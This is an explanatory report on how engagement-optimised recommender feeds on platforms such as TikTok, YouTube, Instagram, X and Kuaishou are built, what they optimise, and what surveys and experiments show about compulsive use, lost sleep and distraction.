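# Engagement optimisation and user harm: compulsive use, lost sleep and distraction on recommender-driven platforms

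## What engagement-optimised platforms are and what harms are alleged

Engagement optimisation means training and tuning an online platform to increase engagement, which here means users' recorded watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and returning. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook all choose what each person sees with software trained largely on this behaviour. Critics say this leads some people to use the platforms more than they intend, and to lose sleep and concentration as a result. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, sets out the charge in roughly these terms. The dispute has also reached the courts, where a US jury found Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and YouTube liable in March 2026, after TikTok had settled.

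### From friends' posts to recommended videos

The older kind of feed is chronological. It lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without guessing what she likes. Someone who follows fifty people sees what those fifty people posted, and she has finished when she reaches the posts she read yesterday.

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. In *Better Feeds*, an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use the term "candidate items" for the posts or videos that might interest a user at a given moment. The software predicts what the user would do with each candidate (click on it, like it, watch it to the end), and a formula turns the predictions into a ranked feed. One platform may run many of these systems at once, for the main feed, the adverts,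 the order of comments, the suggested accounts and the notifications.

TikTok's For You page is the clearest example. Its algorithm searches the app's videos and uses the user's past behaviour to predict which one she will most want next, even if she has never heard of its creator. Users spend more than 70% of their TikTok time there, according to *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US government's claim that Meta holds a monopoly. The case was not about addiction, but the judge had to establish how people now use these apps, and his findings are unusually detailed. Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest goes on short videos by strangers. This change is recent and still under way. In the two years to January 2025,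 the share of Facebook time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter, while the share spent on Reels, Meta's short videos, more than doubled.

Friends' posts run out, as Instagram staff complained in an internal document, but strangers' videos practically never do. This endless supply makes it worth building infinite scroll, a feed that keeps loading new items and so has no natural stopping point, and autoplay, which starts the next video without any action by the user. Facebook in the mid-2010s was mainly a place to see what friends were doing, so studies of it from those years examined a rather different product from today's recommender-driven platforms.

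The chronological feed, which preceded recommender systems, also has flaws. Moehring and colleagues point out that it rewards spam-like posting, and they argue for improving recommender systems rather than abandoning them.

### Why advertising rewards time spent

Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use. Meta earns its money by auctioning places in the feed to advertisers, and its advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. The more posts people scroll past, the more adverts they see. If one post in five is an advert, a person who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening sees 40 adverts. If a better-chosen feed keeps her there for 250 posts, she sees 50.

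Meta could also sell more by raising the proportion of adverts users see, which the industry calls ad load, but users may then spend less time on the platform. When Facebook withheld all adverts from a small group of users, they spent 7% more time there. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described ad load to his board as a "tax". The US District Court for the District of Columbia read the evidence as showing that users prefer fewer adverts, but only slightly, and fewer than 0.01% of users have taken up the paid, advert-free versions that Meta offers in Europe. Meta therefore gains when users stay longer, but accepts some loss of that time in order to sell adverts.

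The pressure inside the companies is shorter-term. Moehring and colleagues say that product teams' rewards depend on showing gains in use over the current week, month and quarter, and that investors favour companies that can deliver large audiences.

None of this amounts to harm. Newspapers also sell more advertising when people read more of them. A company planning for the long term also has reason to care about retention (whether, and how soon, a user comes back), which could suffer if people came to resent the hours they spent. But the incentive makes it possible for what a platform measures to differ from what its users would endorse. Zuckerberg conceded one such gap in a 2018 note, which Moehring and colleagues quote, saying that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

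### How many people, and for how long

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, publishes the best regular figures for the United States. Its *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,511 adults between January and June 2026, and Bonnett (2026) reports the share of adults who use each platform in *Americans Use YouTube More Than Any Other Social Media*. In its latest survey of teenagers, in autumn 2025, Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. Pew's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports how often they use the platforms.

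| Platform | US adults who use it | US teens who use it | Teens who use it daily | Teens on it "almost constantly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | about nine in ten | about three-quarters | about one in five |
| Facebook | 70% | 31% | 20% | 3% |
| Instagram | just over half | about six in ten or more | 55% | 12% |
| TikTok | 37% | about six in ten or more | 61% | 21% |

When Snapchat is included, 36% of teenagers say they are on at least one of the five platforms almost constantly. Adults are less regular users. In Pew's 2025 survey, which MarketingProfs' *Social media platform trends in the US* summarises, 52% of adults visited Facebook daily and 48% visited YouTube daily, which means many of YouTube's adult users visit only occasionally.

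Figures for time spent are much less reliable than figures for which platforms people use. The research firm Ampere Analysis puts the average American or British adult at 1 hour 46 minutes a day on social media and 1 hour 35 minutes on YouTube, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), but it counts time twice when someone scrolls while watching television. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) gives 51 minutes a day on YouTube for British adults, excluding viewing on television sets. For TikTok, Negreiro and Anaç report 137 minutes a day per user, while Flores-Marquez, in *US Teen Digital Habits 2026*, forecasts 78 minutes for American teenagers, supposedly its keenest audience. Different definitions probably explain part of that gap (an average over users is higher than an average over everybody), but seem unlikely to explain all of it.

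The Survey Center on American Life (2026) found that teenagers spend an average of at least 2.8 hours a day on social media. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media charity, found that a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, including television and games as well as social media. Short-form video had the highest daily participation of any activity the charity measured.

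Long hours on a platform are not necessarily too many in the eyes of its users. Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, report from the same autumn survey that 28% of teenage TikTok users think they spend too much time on it, 63% call the amount about right, and 9% would like more. The share who say "too much" is 19% for both Instagram and Snapchat. Parents are more likely to be critical, with 44% of those whose teenagers use TikTok saying their teenagers spend too much time on it.

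### The chain of claims

People who say that these platforms harm their users are usually making several claims at once. Taken apart, they are:

1. **The objective raises use.** People spend more time on a platform, and return more often, because the company optimises it for engagement.
2. **Some of that use becomes compulsive.** It continues against the user's own intention to stop or cut down.
3. **Use takes time from sleep.** Researchers call this sleep displacement: sleep lost because the time went to the platform.
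4. **Use divides or weakens attention.** Dividing it means interrupting whatever else the person is doing. Weakening it means leaving her less able to concentrate later, with the phone away, which is a much bigger claim.
5. **The user is worse off on balance**, after counting the entertainment, company and information she got in return.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A feed that gets better at finding good videos can raise use without making anyone compulsive. Someone who cannot stop checking Instagram at lunch may sleep well. Someone may lose half an hour of sleep to her phone and concentrate no worse the next day, and another person may lose both sleep and concentration and still be glad, all things considered, of the friends she talks to at midnight. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A person can stay up late watching videos with no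 loss of control, because she would rather watch than sleep.

Teenagers in the Pew survey make the same distinction. Faverio and colleagues found that 37% of teenage TikTok users say the app has hurt the amount of sleep they get, and 29% say it has hurt their productivity. Only 9% say it has hurt their mental health, while 19% say it has helped and 71% report no effect. Mental health is only one part of overall wellbeing, and teenagers may be poor judges of it. Still, anyone who infers overall harm from lost sleep has to explain why so many of the teenagers who report losing sleep do not say the app has hurt their mental health.

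Every claim on the list also needs a comparison, which could be the same app with a chronological feed, the same app without autoplay, or no app at all. A teenager without TikTok might sleep, or she might watch television until one in the morning. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from using different comparisons.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Pew's figures come from a survey taken at one point in time. Such surveys are good for finding out how common something is and which things occur together, but bad at showing which causes which. If teenagers who scroll at midnight sleep less, the scrolling may be keeping them awake, teenagers who cannot sleep may be reaching for their phones, or some worry may be causing both. Pew addressed this by asking teenagers directly how TikTok had affected their sleep, but their answers are reliable only to the extent that they can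 know how they would have slept without it.

In studies that follow people over time, researchers ask the same people the same questions again months or years later. They can then check which change came first. They can also compare each person with herself at different times, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as temperament or family background. This comparison does not remove the effect of changing circumstances, such as exams, a new school or a break-up, which can increase scrolling and reduce sleep in the same month.

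Randomised experiments let chance decide who gets a treatment. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is an effect of the treatment. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay or require some users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. This is the strongest causal evidence available to outsiders, but it only measures the effect of what the researchers randomised. People who leave Facebook lose event invitations and messages from family as well as the ranked feed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the ranking. The participants are also people willing to leave, and their friends usually stay. Outages and national bans are close to experiments because the service disappears for reasons unrelated to any one user.

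The platforms can run much more precise tests by changing a single feature for a random group of users, as Facebook did with adverts. But they mostly record clicks and time spent, and many effects worth knowing about may take longer to appear than a product team is willing to wait. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to run holdout experiments, in which some users keep the old design for 12 months or more while everyone else gets the changes, and to publish the results.

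Outsiders usually learn of such tests from internal company documents. These are good evidence of what a company knew, measured and wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened to users, because an employee's worried email is still one person's opinion, and each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that suit it. In the antitrust case against Meta, for example, the company's witnesses testified that adverts were benign, but the emails showed that executives believed otherwise. Only the experiment established that the effect was real and fairly small.

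### How to read an effect size

Studies measure sleep in minutes, attention in test scores and well-being on questionnaires. To compare results across these measures, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the measure across people. Suppose teenagers sleep 7.5 hours a night on average with an SD of one hour, so about two-thirds get between 6.5 and 8.5 hours. Half of them, chosen at random, give up an app and then sleep six minutes longer on average than the other half. The effect is 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1 SD, which would move a teenager from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium (half an hour of sleep in this example) and 0.8 is large.

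An average gain of six minutes, about 0.1 SD, could mean that everybody had been losing six minutes to the app, or that one teenager in ten had been losing an hour and the rest nothing. The charge against the platforms is largely about a minority who cannot stop, so a small average effect is compatible with that charge being right or wrong.

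## How feeds are trained to hold attention

Most large feeds turn candidate items into a ranked feed in much the same way, and X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to follow because it has published its code. X (2026) described the design of its For You feed in May, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the fuller August version, adds many of the numbers.

### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

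When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. The rest come from strangers, and the software finds them with a shortcut called retrieval because it has no time to examine every post on the platform closely. One neural network turns the user and her recent activity into a long list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get a rough measure of how well they match, and keeps the posts that match best. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen and posts from people she has blocked or muted.

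A larger model next predicts what she would do with each remaining candidate. In May X listed 15 possible actions, including liking, replying, following the author and lingering over the post, but also muting, blocking and reporting. By August there were about sixty predictions, one of them an estimate of how many seconds she would spend looking. The software combines them with a simple sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

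Here p₁ is the prediction for the first kind of behaviour, which can be a probability (a 10% chance of a like) or a duration (15 seconds of viewing). The weight w₁ is the value the company puts on that behaviour. The other terms work the same way, for all n behaviours. Behaviour such as blocking has a negative weight, which pushes down posts the user would probably dislike.

The software then adjusts the scores and sorts the candidates by them. X, for example, multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also reduces the score of an author's second post in the same batch to 62.5% of its value, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. The software selects the top 50 posts, and about 35 reach the user. The extras replace any posts that fail a last check for things like spam and violence.

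The app logs what she does with those 35 posts. Her latest actions affect which candidates the software retrieves next time, and the full log becomes training data for later versions of the model. A post she liked is an example of what someone with her history likes, and a post she scrolled past is an example of what such a person doesn't like.

Engineers train the prediction model to be accurate, but accuracy alone does not hold anyone's attention. A model that predicts exactly when people get bored could also be used to help them stop. Feeds push people towards more use because of the weights placed on the model's predictions, and because the company keeps whichever version of the feed gets better numbers in live experiments. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) reports that YouTube used these experiments to make the final decision on any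 new model, measuring click-through rate, watch time and other forms of engagement.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. A click counted the same whether the viewer stayed for ten minutes or left after five seconds, so misleading titles and thumbnails did well. The company then changed its suggestions to favour watch time. VideoNuze reports that views fell by about 20% in one day, and the engineer in charge of search and discovery later recalled near-panic among the staff.

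In a post for video-makers that August, YouTube reported that total viewing time had risen immediately after the change and kept rising. The company wanted its suggestions to lengthen the whole viewing session, including the videos watched after the next one. YouTube then extended the change to its search results and summed up its tests as "less clicking, more watching".

The company justified using watch time by saying that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This is reasonable compared with counting clicks, since someone who stays for a whole video has probably got more from it than someone who left at once. But the link between watching more and being happier is an assumption, and a company that measures only watch time cannot tell when it is false.

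To rank videos by watch time, YouTube needed to predict the watch time of every video it might show. Users don't click most of the videos on their screens, so those videos have a watch time of zero, and a useful prediction has to combine the chance of a click with how long the user then watches. Covington and colleagues did this by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to clicks, logistic regression estimates the odds of a click (the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click). Their version weights each clicked video in training by the number of seconds the user watched it and gives each unclicked video a weight of one.

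Suppose YouTube shows N videos and users click on k of them, watching for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ seconds. With the new weights the odds become:

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ (N − k)

Dividing the top and the bottom by N gives:

odds = E[T] ÷ (1 − P)

E[T] is the average watch time per video shown, counting unclicked videos as zero, and P is the share of videos that users click. When P is small, 1 − P is nearly 1, so the weighted odds are nearly the same as the average watch time. If YouTube shows 1,000 videos and users click on 20 of them, watching each for 300 seconds, the average watch time is 6,000 ÷ 1,000, or 6 seconds. The weighted odds are 6,000 ÷ 980, or about 6.1.

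*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* gives a fuller derivation and shows that the same reasoning holds for a single user and a single video. It also tests the approximation on simulated data. The odds matched the average watch time to within about 0.1% when one video in a thousand was clicked, but when half the videos were clicked, the odds were 12.6 and the true average was 6.3.

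The method worked well for YouTube. When the engineers went back to weighting clicked and unclicked videos equally, their measure of how much watch time the model ranked in the wrong order rose by 4.1%. They also gave every user the same number of training examples in the earlier stage, which finds candidate videos. Otherwise, a small group of very heavy users would have dominated the training. This gives some protection against a feed built around the habits of its most compulsive viewers, though the engineers did it because it improved their live metrics.

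"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" (2016) acknowledges that "we rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction". YouTube had thumbs-up buttons and surveys at the time, but it trained the model that finds candidate videos on completed views because there were vastly more of them.

### Why watch time favours long videos

A feed that plays videos automatically has no clicks to learn from. *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a public dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, notes that viewing time therefore becomes an important sign of satisfaction in the app's autoplaying view. YouTube's approximation also fails in such feeds, because every video gets some viewing. Engineers can make it work by counting a rarer event, such as watching beyond some threshold, as a click.

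Ranking by raw watch time favours long videos, even ones that users abandon. If a user watches a one-minute clip to the end, the app records 60 seconds. If she gives up on a ten-minute video after a minute and a half, it records 90, so the abandoned video ranks higher. Models trained on such data exaggerate the difference. In the tests in *DVR* (2022), they overestimated watch time for long videos, underestimated it for short ones and recommended almost no short videos. The exaggeration can grow, because a feed that shows more long videos collects more data about them.

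The usual correction is to compare each view with views of videos of similar length. *DVR* uses "watch-time gain", which measures how far a view's watch time is above or below the usual figure for that length. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, 2022) groups videos by length and predicts the percentile of a view's watch time within its group. Sixty seconds might be at the 80th percentile for one-minute clips, while 90 seconds might be only at the 30th for ten-minute videos. The system then converts the percentile back into seconds, so a long video that people like still gets credit for the extra viewing time.

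Watch time needs a further correction when a user finishes a video. Someone who watches a 15-second clip to the end might have watched for a full minute if the clip had been longer, or might have been about to leave. The log records 15 seconds in both cases. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) therefore estimates how long the user would have watched if the video had not ended.

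All of this makes the feed better at finding what interests people, but the feed is still optimised for viewing time. Zhan reports that the correction substantially increased video consumption when Kuaishou adopted it.

### Training for the next visit

Some platforms also train their feeds for retention. Retention is much harder to build into a score than watch time, because a user returns or doesn't after seeing dozens of videos, and no single video accounts for the outcome.

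Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe Kuaishou's solution in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. The system keeps the ordinary prediction models and the weighted sum, but uses reinforcement learning to set the weights. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn a better reward. Each time a user requests more videos, the system uses her profile, her recent history and the context of the request to set eight weights between 0 and 4. The weights apply to predictions of watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. The app then shows her the six videos with the highest scores.

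When she leaves, a clock starts, and it stops when she next opens the app. The training tries to minimise the total of these gaps:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is 0.95, so later gaps count slightly less. Shorter gaps mean more frequent visits.

Three difficulties complicate the training:

- People come back for reasons unrelated to the feed, such as a big news event, so the system divides each actual gap by a predicted one.
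- Heavy users return quickly whatever they see, so the engineers trained separate policies for heavy and light users.
- The reward arrives hours or days late, so they added an immediate reward, made up of the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares.

The training formula for Kuaishou's deployed system weighted the immediate reward and the return-time reward equally, so the system was still trained to increase watch time as well as retention.

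Cai and colleagues tested the system on a random group of users and compared them with a group whose feed used weights from a standard search method. After about 100 days, the test group was opening the app 0.45% more often, its number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and its next-day retention was 0.053% higher. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, 0.45% is one extra visit roughly every three weeks. These effects are tiny for each user, though Cai and colleagues say that even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant on a platform of this size. The comparison feed was also a tuned recommender system, so the test measures the effect of one refinement. Only experiments that remove the ranking can measure its whole effect on use.

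Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of user satisfaction. It often is, since people stop visiting apps that bore them. But people also return to apps they would rather leave alone, and the time between visits does not distinguish the two cases.

### What the platforms optimise now

X disclosed its working weights on 13 August 2026, as reported by Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A marketing firm's guide, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), lists them in full. Some of the main ones were:

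| Predicted behaviour | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Each second spent looking | 0.004 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular viewer will act, and does not count what other people have already done. Many people misread it and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). The weights are also partly a correction for rarity. Hardly anyone reports posts, so without a large weight the predicted chance of a report would never affect the order.

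Despite its small weight, viewing time can add more to a post's score than a deliberate positive action such as a like or a reply. For example, a post might have a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.1% chance of a "not interested" and an expected 15 seconds of viewing. The like would contribute 0.05, the reply 0.05, the "not interested" −0.043 and the viewing time 0.06.

This differs from the formula Twitter published in 2023, which did not appear to use predictions of lingering. The Knight First Amendment Institute praised that omission at the time, arguing that rewarding such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. It also praised the large negative weight on "not interested", which X has kept.

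X keeps adjusting the weights. By early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had changed to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release. X had also begun to check for labels on posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post labelled for reply-fishing, but the public code leaves out the final switch, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is in force.

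Much less is public about the other platforms. For TikTok, the best evidence is an internal document that *The New York Times* obtained in 2021. It included a simplified score that, like X's, added up predicted likes, comments, playing time and plays, each multiplied by a value. According to the document, TikTok aimed to gain daily users by improving retention and time spent. TikTok may well have changed the details since. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2025 that watch time, likes and sends (posts that users pass on privately) were Instagram's most important signals.

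YouTube has moved furthest from raw watch time, at least in its public statements. A paper on its ranking system, reproduced in Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper*, describes conflicting goals and mentions videos that users rate highly and share, as well as those they watch. Fortune (2019) reported on new internal metrics, but the company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time. Two years later, YouTube explained that it asks viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. These predictions can then feed into a video's ranking score, as predicted likes do.

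The models that make the predictions have changed more than the formula has. In 2016 YouTube's engineers fed their ranking model hundreds of features, many of which took considerable manual work to prepare. X's current system, which PPC Land dates to January 2026, uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok-1. X says it has removed every hand-made feature, so the model learns what is relevant from the sequence of a user's past actions.

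X's model still scores candidates one at a time. Some newer systems instead generate the identifiers of the next videos directly, much as a chatbot generates words. Engineers at Kuaishou described one called OneRec in 2025, and engineers at Google described another, PLUM, for YouTube. Where such a model replaces the scoring stage, outsiders may have no short list of weights to read, and the company's priorities would instead be in the data and rewards used to train it.

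### Three videos in two orders

Suppose a feed has three videos to offer a user: a ten-minute commentary on a celebrity quarrel, a three-minute cooking lesson and a 45-second comedy sketch. The model predicts how long she will watch each one and how likely she is to give it four or five stars if asked. The first score is the predicted watch time in seconds. The second is that number plus 200 times the predicted chance of a high rating.

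| Video | Predicted watch time | Chance of a high rating | Score on watch time alone | Score with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 240 seconds | 20% | 240 (1st) | 240 + 40 = 280 (2nd) |
| Cooking lesson | 150 seconds | 70% | 150 (2nd) | 150 + 140 = 290 (1st) |
| Comedy sketch | 40 seconds | 90% | 40 (3rd) | 40 + 180 = 220 (3rd) |

The cooking lesson now comes first, and the user will probably spend less time on the first video she sees. But this change depends on the weight given to satisfaction surveys. At 100 points, the quarrel would still rank first, by 260 to 220. The cooking lesson overtakes it only above 180 points, and the sketch, which she would like best, reaches first place only above 550. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses satisfaction surveys in its ranking even if they hardly affect what anyone sees. An outsider would need to know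 the weight to judge the claim, and YouTube has not disclosed it.

### What the score leaves out

None of the 15 predictions that X listed in May, or of Kuaishou's eight, concerns the time of night, how long the user has already been scrolling or whether she would like to stop. The time may still be an input to the predictions without being part of the goal. If people tend to watch calm videos for longer at one in the morning, a model that is given the time will predict this, and the feed will show more calm videos at that hour because they keep people watching.

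The log also contains little evidence of a user's wish to stop using the app. She can mark a post "not interested", but that only records an objection to the post, and she may enjoy every post while wishing she had gone to bed an hour ago. If she closes the app halfway through a video because she has to be up at six, the log records a short view, which looks like mild evidence that she disliked the video.

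Kuaishou's retention objective trains the feed to minimise the time between a user's visits, which can favour interrupted sleep. A user who puts her phone down at eleven at night and picks it up at seven has been away for eight hours. If she wakes at three and checks the app, the gap is only four hours, which counts as a better result. Dividing by the predicted gap would reduce this effect if the prediction accounts for sleep. Nothing in the objective itself rewards leaving a user asleep, so the effect could arise without anyone at Kuaishou intending it.

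The exceptions that platforms document mostly concern the quality of posts. YouTube surveys users about the video, and X uses labels to penalise posts in which users beg for replies. YouTube and TikTok also offer bedtime reminders, which do address late-night use, but these interrupt the feed without changing how it ranks videos. If the user dismisses the reminder, the feed still shows the highest-scoring video next.

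## What ranking, autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications each add to use

Someone may spend an hour on Instagram because of her friends, the videos, the order in which the app shows posts, or the lack of a prompt to stop. Experiments that change one feature at a time can separate these causes, although in practice the features overlap. For example, switching to a chronological feed changes the order of posts but usually also removes most posts by strangers, so an experiment that makes this switch measures the combined effect of both changes.

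### Ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of ranking, run in cooperation with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For three months, nearly 7,200 adults on Facebook and 8,800 on Instagram had a chronological feed, while a comparison group kept the usual ranking. The participants were heavy users. On Facebook, those who kept the ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, a cut of about a ninth.

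Ranking may account for more than a fifth of the time people spend on Facebook. A chronological feed consists largely of posts from accounts the user follows. She may have found many of those accounts through earlier recommendations, and they stay in her feed when the ranking is removed.

An experiment on X allowed for this by testing the change in both directions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023, about a quarter of whom had already chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those moved to the ranked one scored 0.14 SD higher on a survey-based measure of engagement, enough to take a user from the 50th percentile to about the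 56th. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

One explanation for the difference is that the ranked feed has lasting effects. People who moved to it began following new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that users keep seeing posts from such accounts after the algorithm is turned off. If so, experiments that remove ranking from long-standing users underestimate what it has added over the years. But the evidence for this is stronger for political opinions than for engagement, where the two estimates' margins of error overlap. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from other users.

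Many proposals for reform would keep the ranking but change what it rewards, which seems to reduce time spent much less than removing the ranking does. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rearrange Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months. It tested five alternatives, such as promoting posts that appeal across political divides or adding reliable news, on 9,386 people, including a group whose feeds stayed the same. On average, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so a platform that adopted these rankings everywhere, including in its phone app, might see larger effects. In another test on X, described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people whose feeds had hostile political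 posts filtered out spent slightly less time there.

### Friends' posts and recommended videos

Meta has also tested changes to what users see. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Facebook showed some users 20% more posts from friends and others 20% fewer, and time on Facebook was virtually unchanged in both groups. But when Instagram introduced Reels, its recommended short videos, it withheld them from a control group. Compared with that group, users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that nothing else he could think of had changed time spent by close to that amount. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

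This is much larger than the effect of the chronological feed, but it is not the effect of ranking alone, because Reels introduced a new format, a practically endless supply of strangers' videos and the software to choose among them at the same time. An experiment on personalisation would draw short videos for both groups from the same pool and personalise the selection for only one group.

European law requires the largest platforms to offer feeds that do not rely on profiling the user, so TikTok has a setting for this. Comparing people who choose the setting with people who don't would be misleading, since those who look for it are probably already worried about their use. A platform could easily assign the setting to users at random instead.

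Outside researchers can run similar tests only on a small scale. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a purpose-built video site that 30 students used for four days. The home feed, available videos and interface were the same for everyone, and only the recommendations beside each video differed. Students watched for longer per session when those recommendations were similar to the video on screen. This result fits the larger tests, but 30 students are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

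### Autoplay

The effect of autoplay is easier to isolate because switching it off leaves the same programmes available in the same order. Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and had half of them turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. These participants still saw the button for the next episode but had to press it, whereas with autoplay on the episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. The participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, so the results do not depend on their memory.

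Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes, compared with the group that kept it on. These are large effects for people who had been watching about 50 minutes a day in sessions of about 56 minutes. The gap between programmes grew by about 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not clearly change, which suggests that autoplay lengthens sessions without bringing people back sooner.

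The figure of 21 minutes reflects a smaller increase in daily viewing among people without autoplay, not a decrease. Viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix. The result for sessions is easier to interpret, because sessions stayed about the same length in the group with autoplay and became shorter in the group without it. With only 38 people in each group, both estimates could be quite inaccurate.

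Some of the lost minutes may not have been viewing at all. Several participants said they used Netflix for background noise or to fall asleep. Autoplay can keep playing episodes after someone falls asleep, and Netflix would record those episodes as watched.

Before the experiment, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% said they watched a reasonable amount. 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Autoplay is on by default, and in 2023 users could change the setting only on the website, where many may never have looked for it. After the study, participants were split on whether the convenience was worth the extra viewing.

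YouTube's autoplay works much like Netflix's, so the finding probably applies there too, though the size of the effect may differ. It applies less well to TikTok, where users swipe to reach the next video, but swiping is so easy and frequent that users may not be making a decision to continue each time.

### Infinite scroll

Infinite scroll removes a similar small decision, whether to continue at the bottom of a page. There is little direct evidence of its effect. None of the ranking experiments above tested it, because a chronological feed also loads more posts as the user scrolls.

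The best-known public test of infinite scroll was run by Etsy, an online marketplace, and described in 2012 by Dan McKinley, then an engineer there. Etsy gave some shoppers an endless list of search results in place of numbered pages. They clicked on fewer results and bought fewer items through search, although the company had expected them to see and buy more. The test shows that infinite scroll doesn't increase use everywhere, but it is weak evidence about social media, because shoppers are looking for something in particular and people scrolling through Instagram often aren't.

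A social platform could easily test infinite scroll directly by showing two groups the same posts in the same order and requiring one group to press a button after every 20 posts to load more. The Netflix result makes it plausible that the group with the button would stop sooner, but people might also press it without thinking, as they already swipe. Until platforms publish such tests, any estimate of how many minutes infinite scroll adds, including zero, is a guess.

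### Notifications

Ranking, autoplay and infinite scroll work on people who have already opened the app, while notifications bring them to it. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a statistical paper that reanalyses experiments at Netflix, includes a one-week test of push messages (phone alerts, for example about a new show) on about 2,000 members. According to the paper, such messages are known to strongly increase engagement.

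A week is too short to find out whether people tire of the messages. Meta's analytics team reported in 2022 that Facebook had tried sending users only a few, more relevant notifications. Visits fell at first, consistent with the Netflix test, and a team that judged the change after two weeks would have cancelled it. Over the following year the loss disappeared, and people who received fewer notifications ended up using the app more.

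In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to spend two weeks receiving notifications across their whole phone as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than those who received notifications as usual. People who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. These results are mostly about how people felt and do not show how much time notifications add to use of any one platform.

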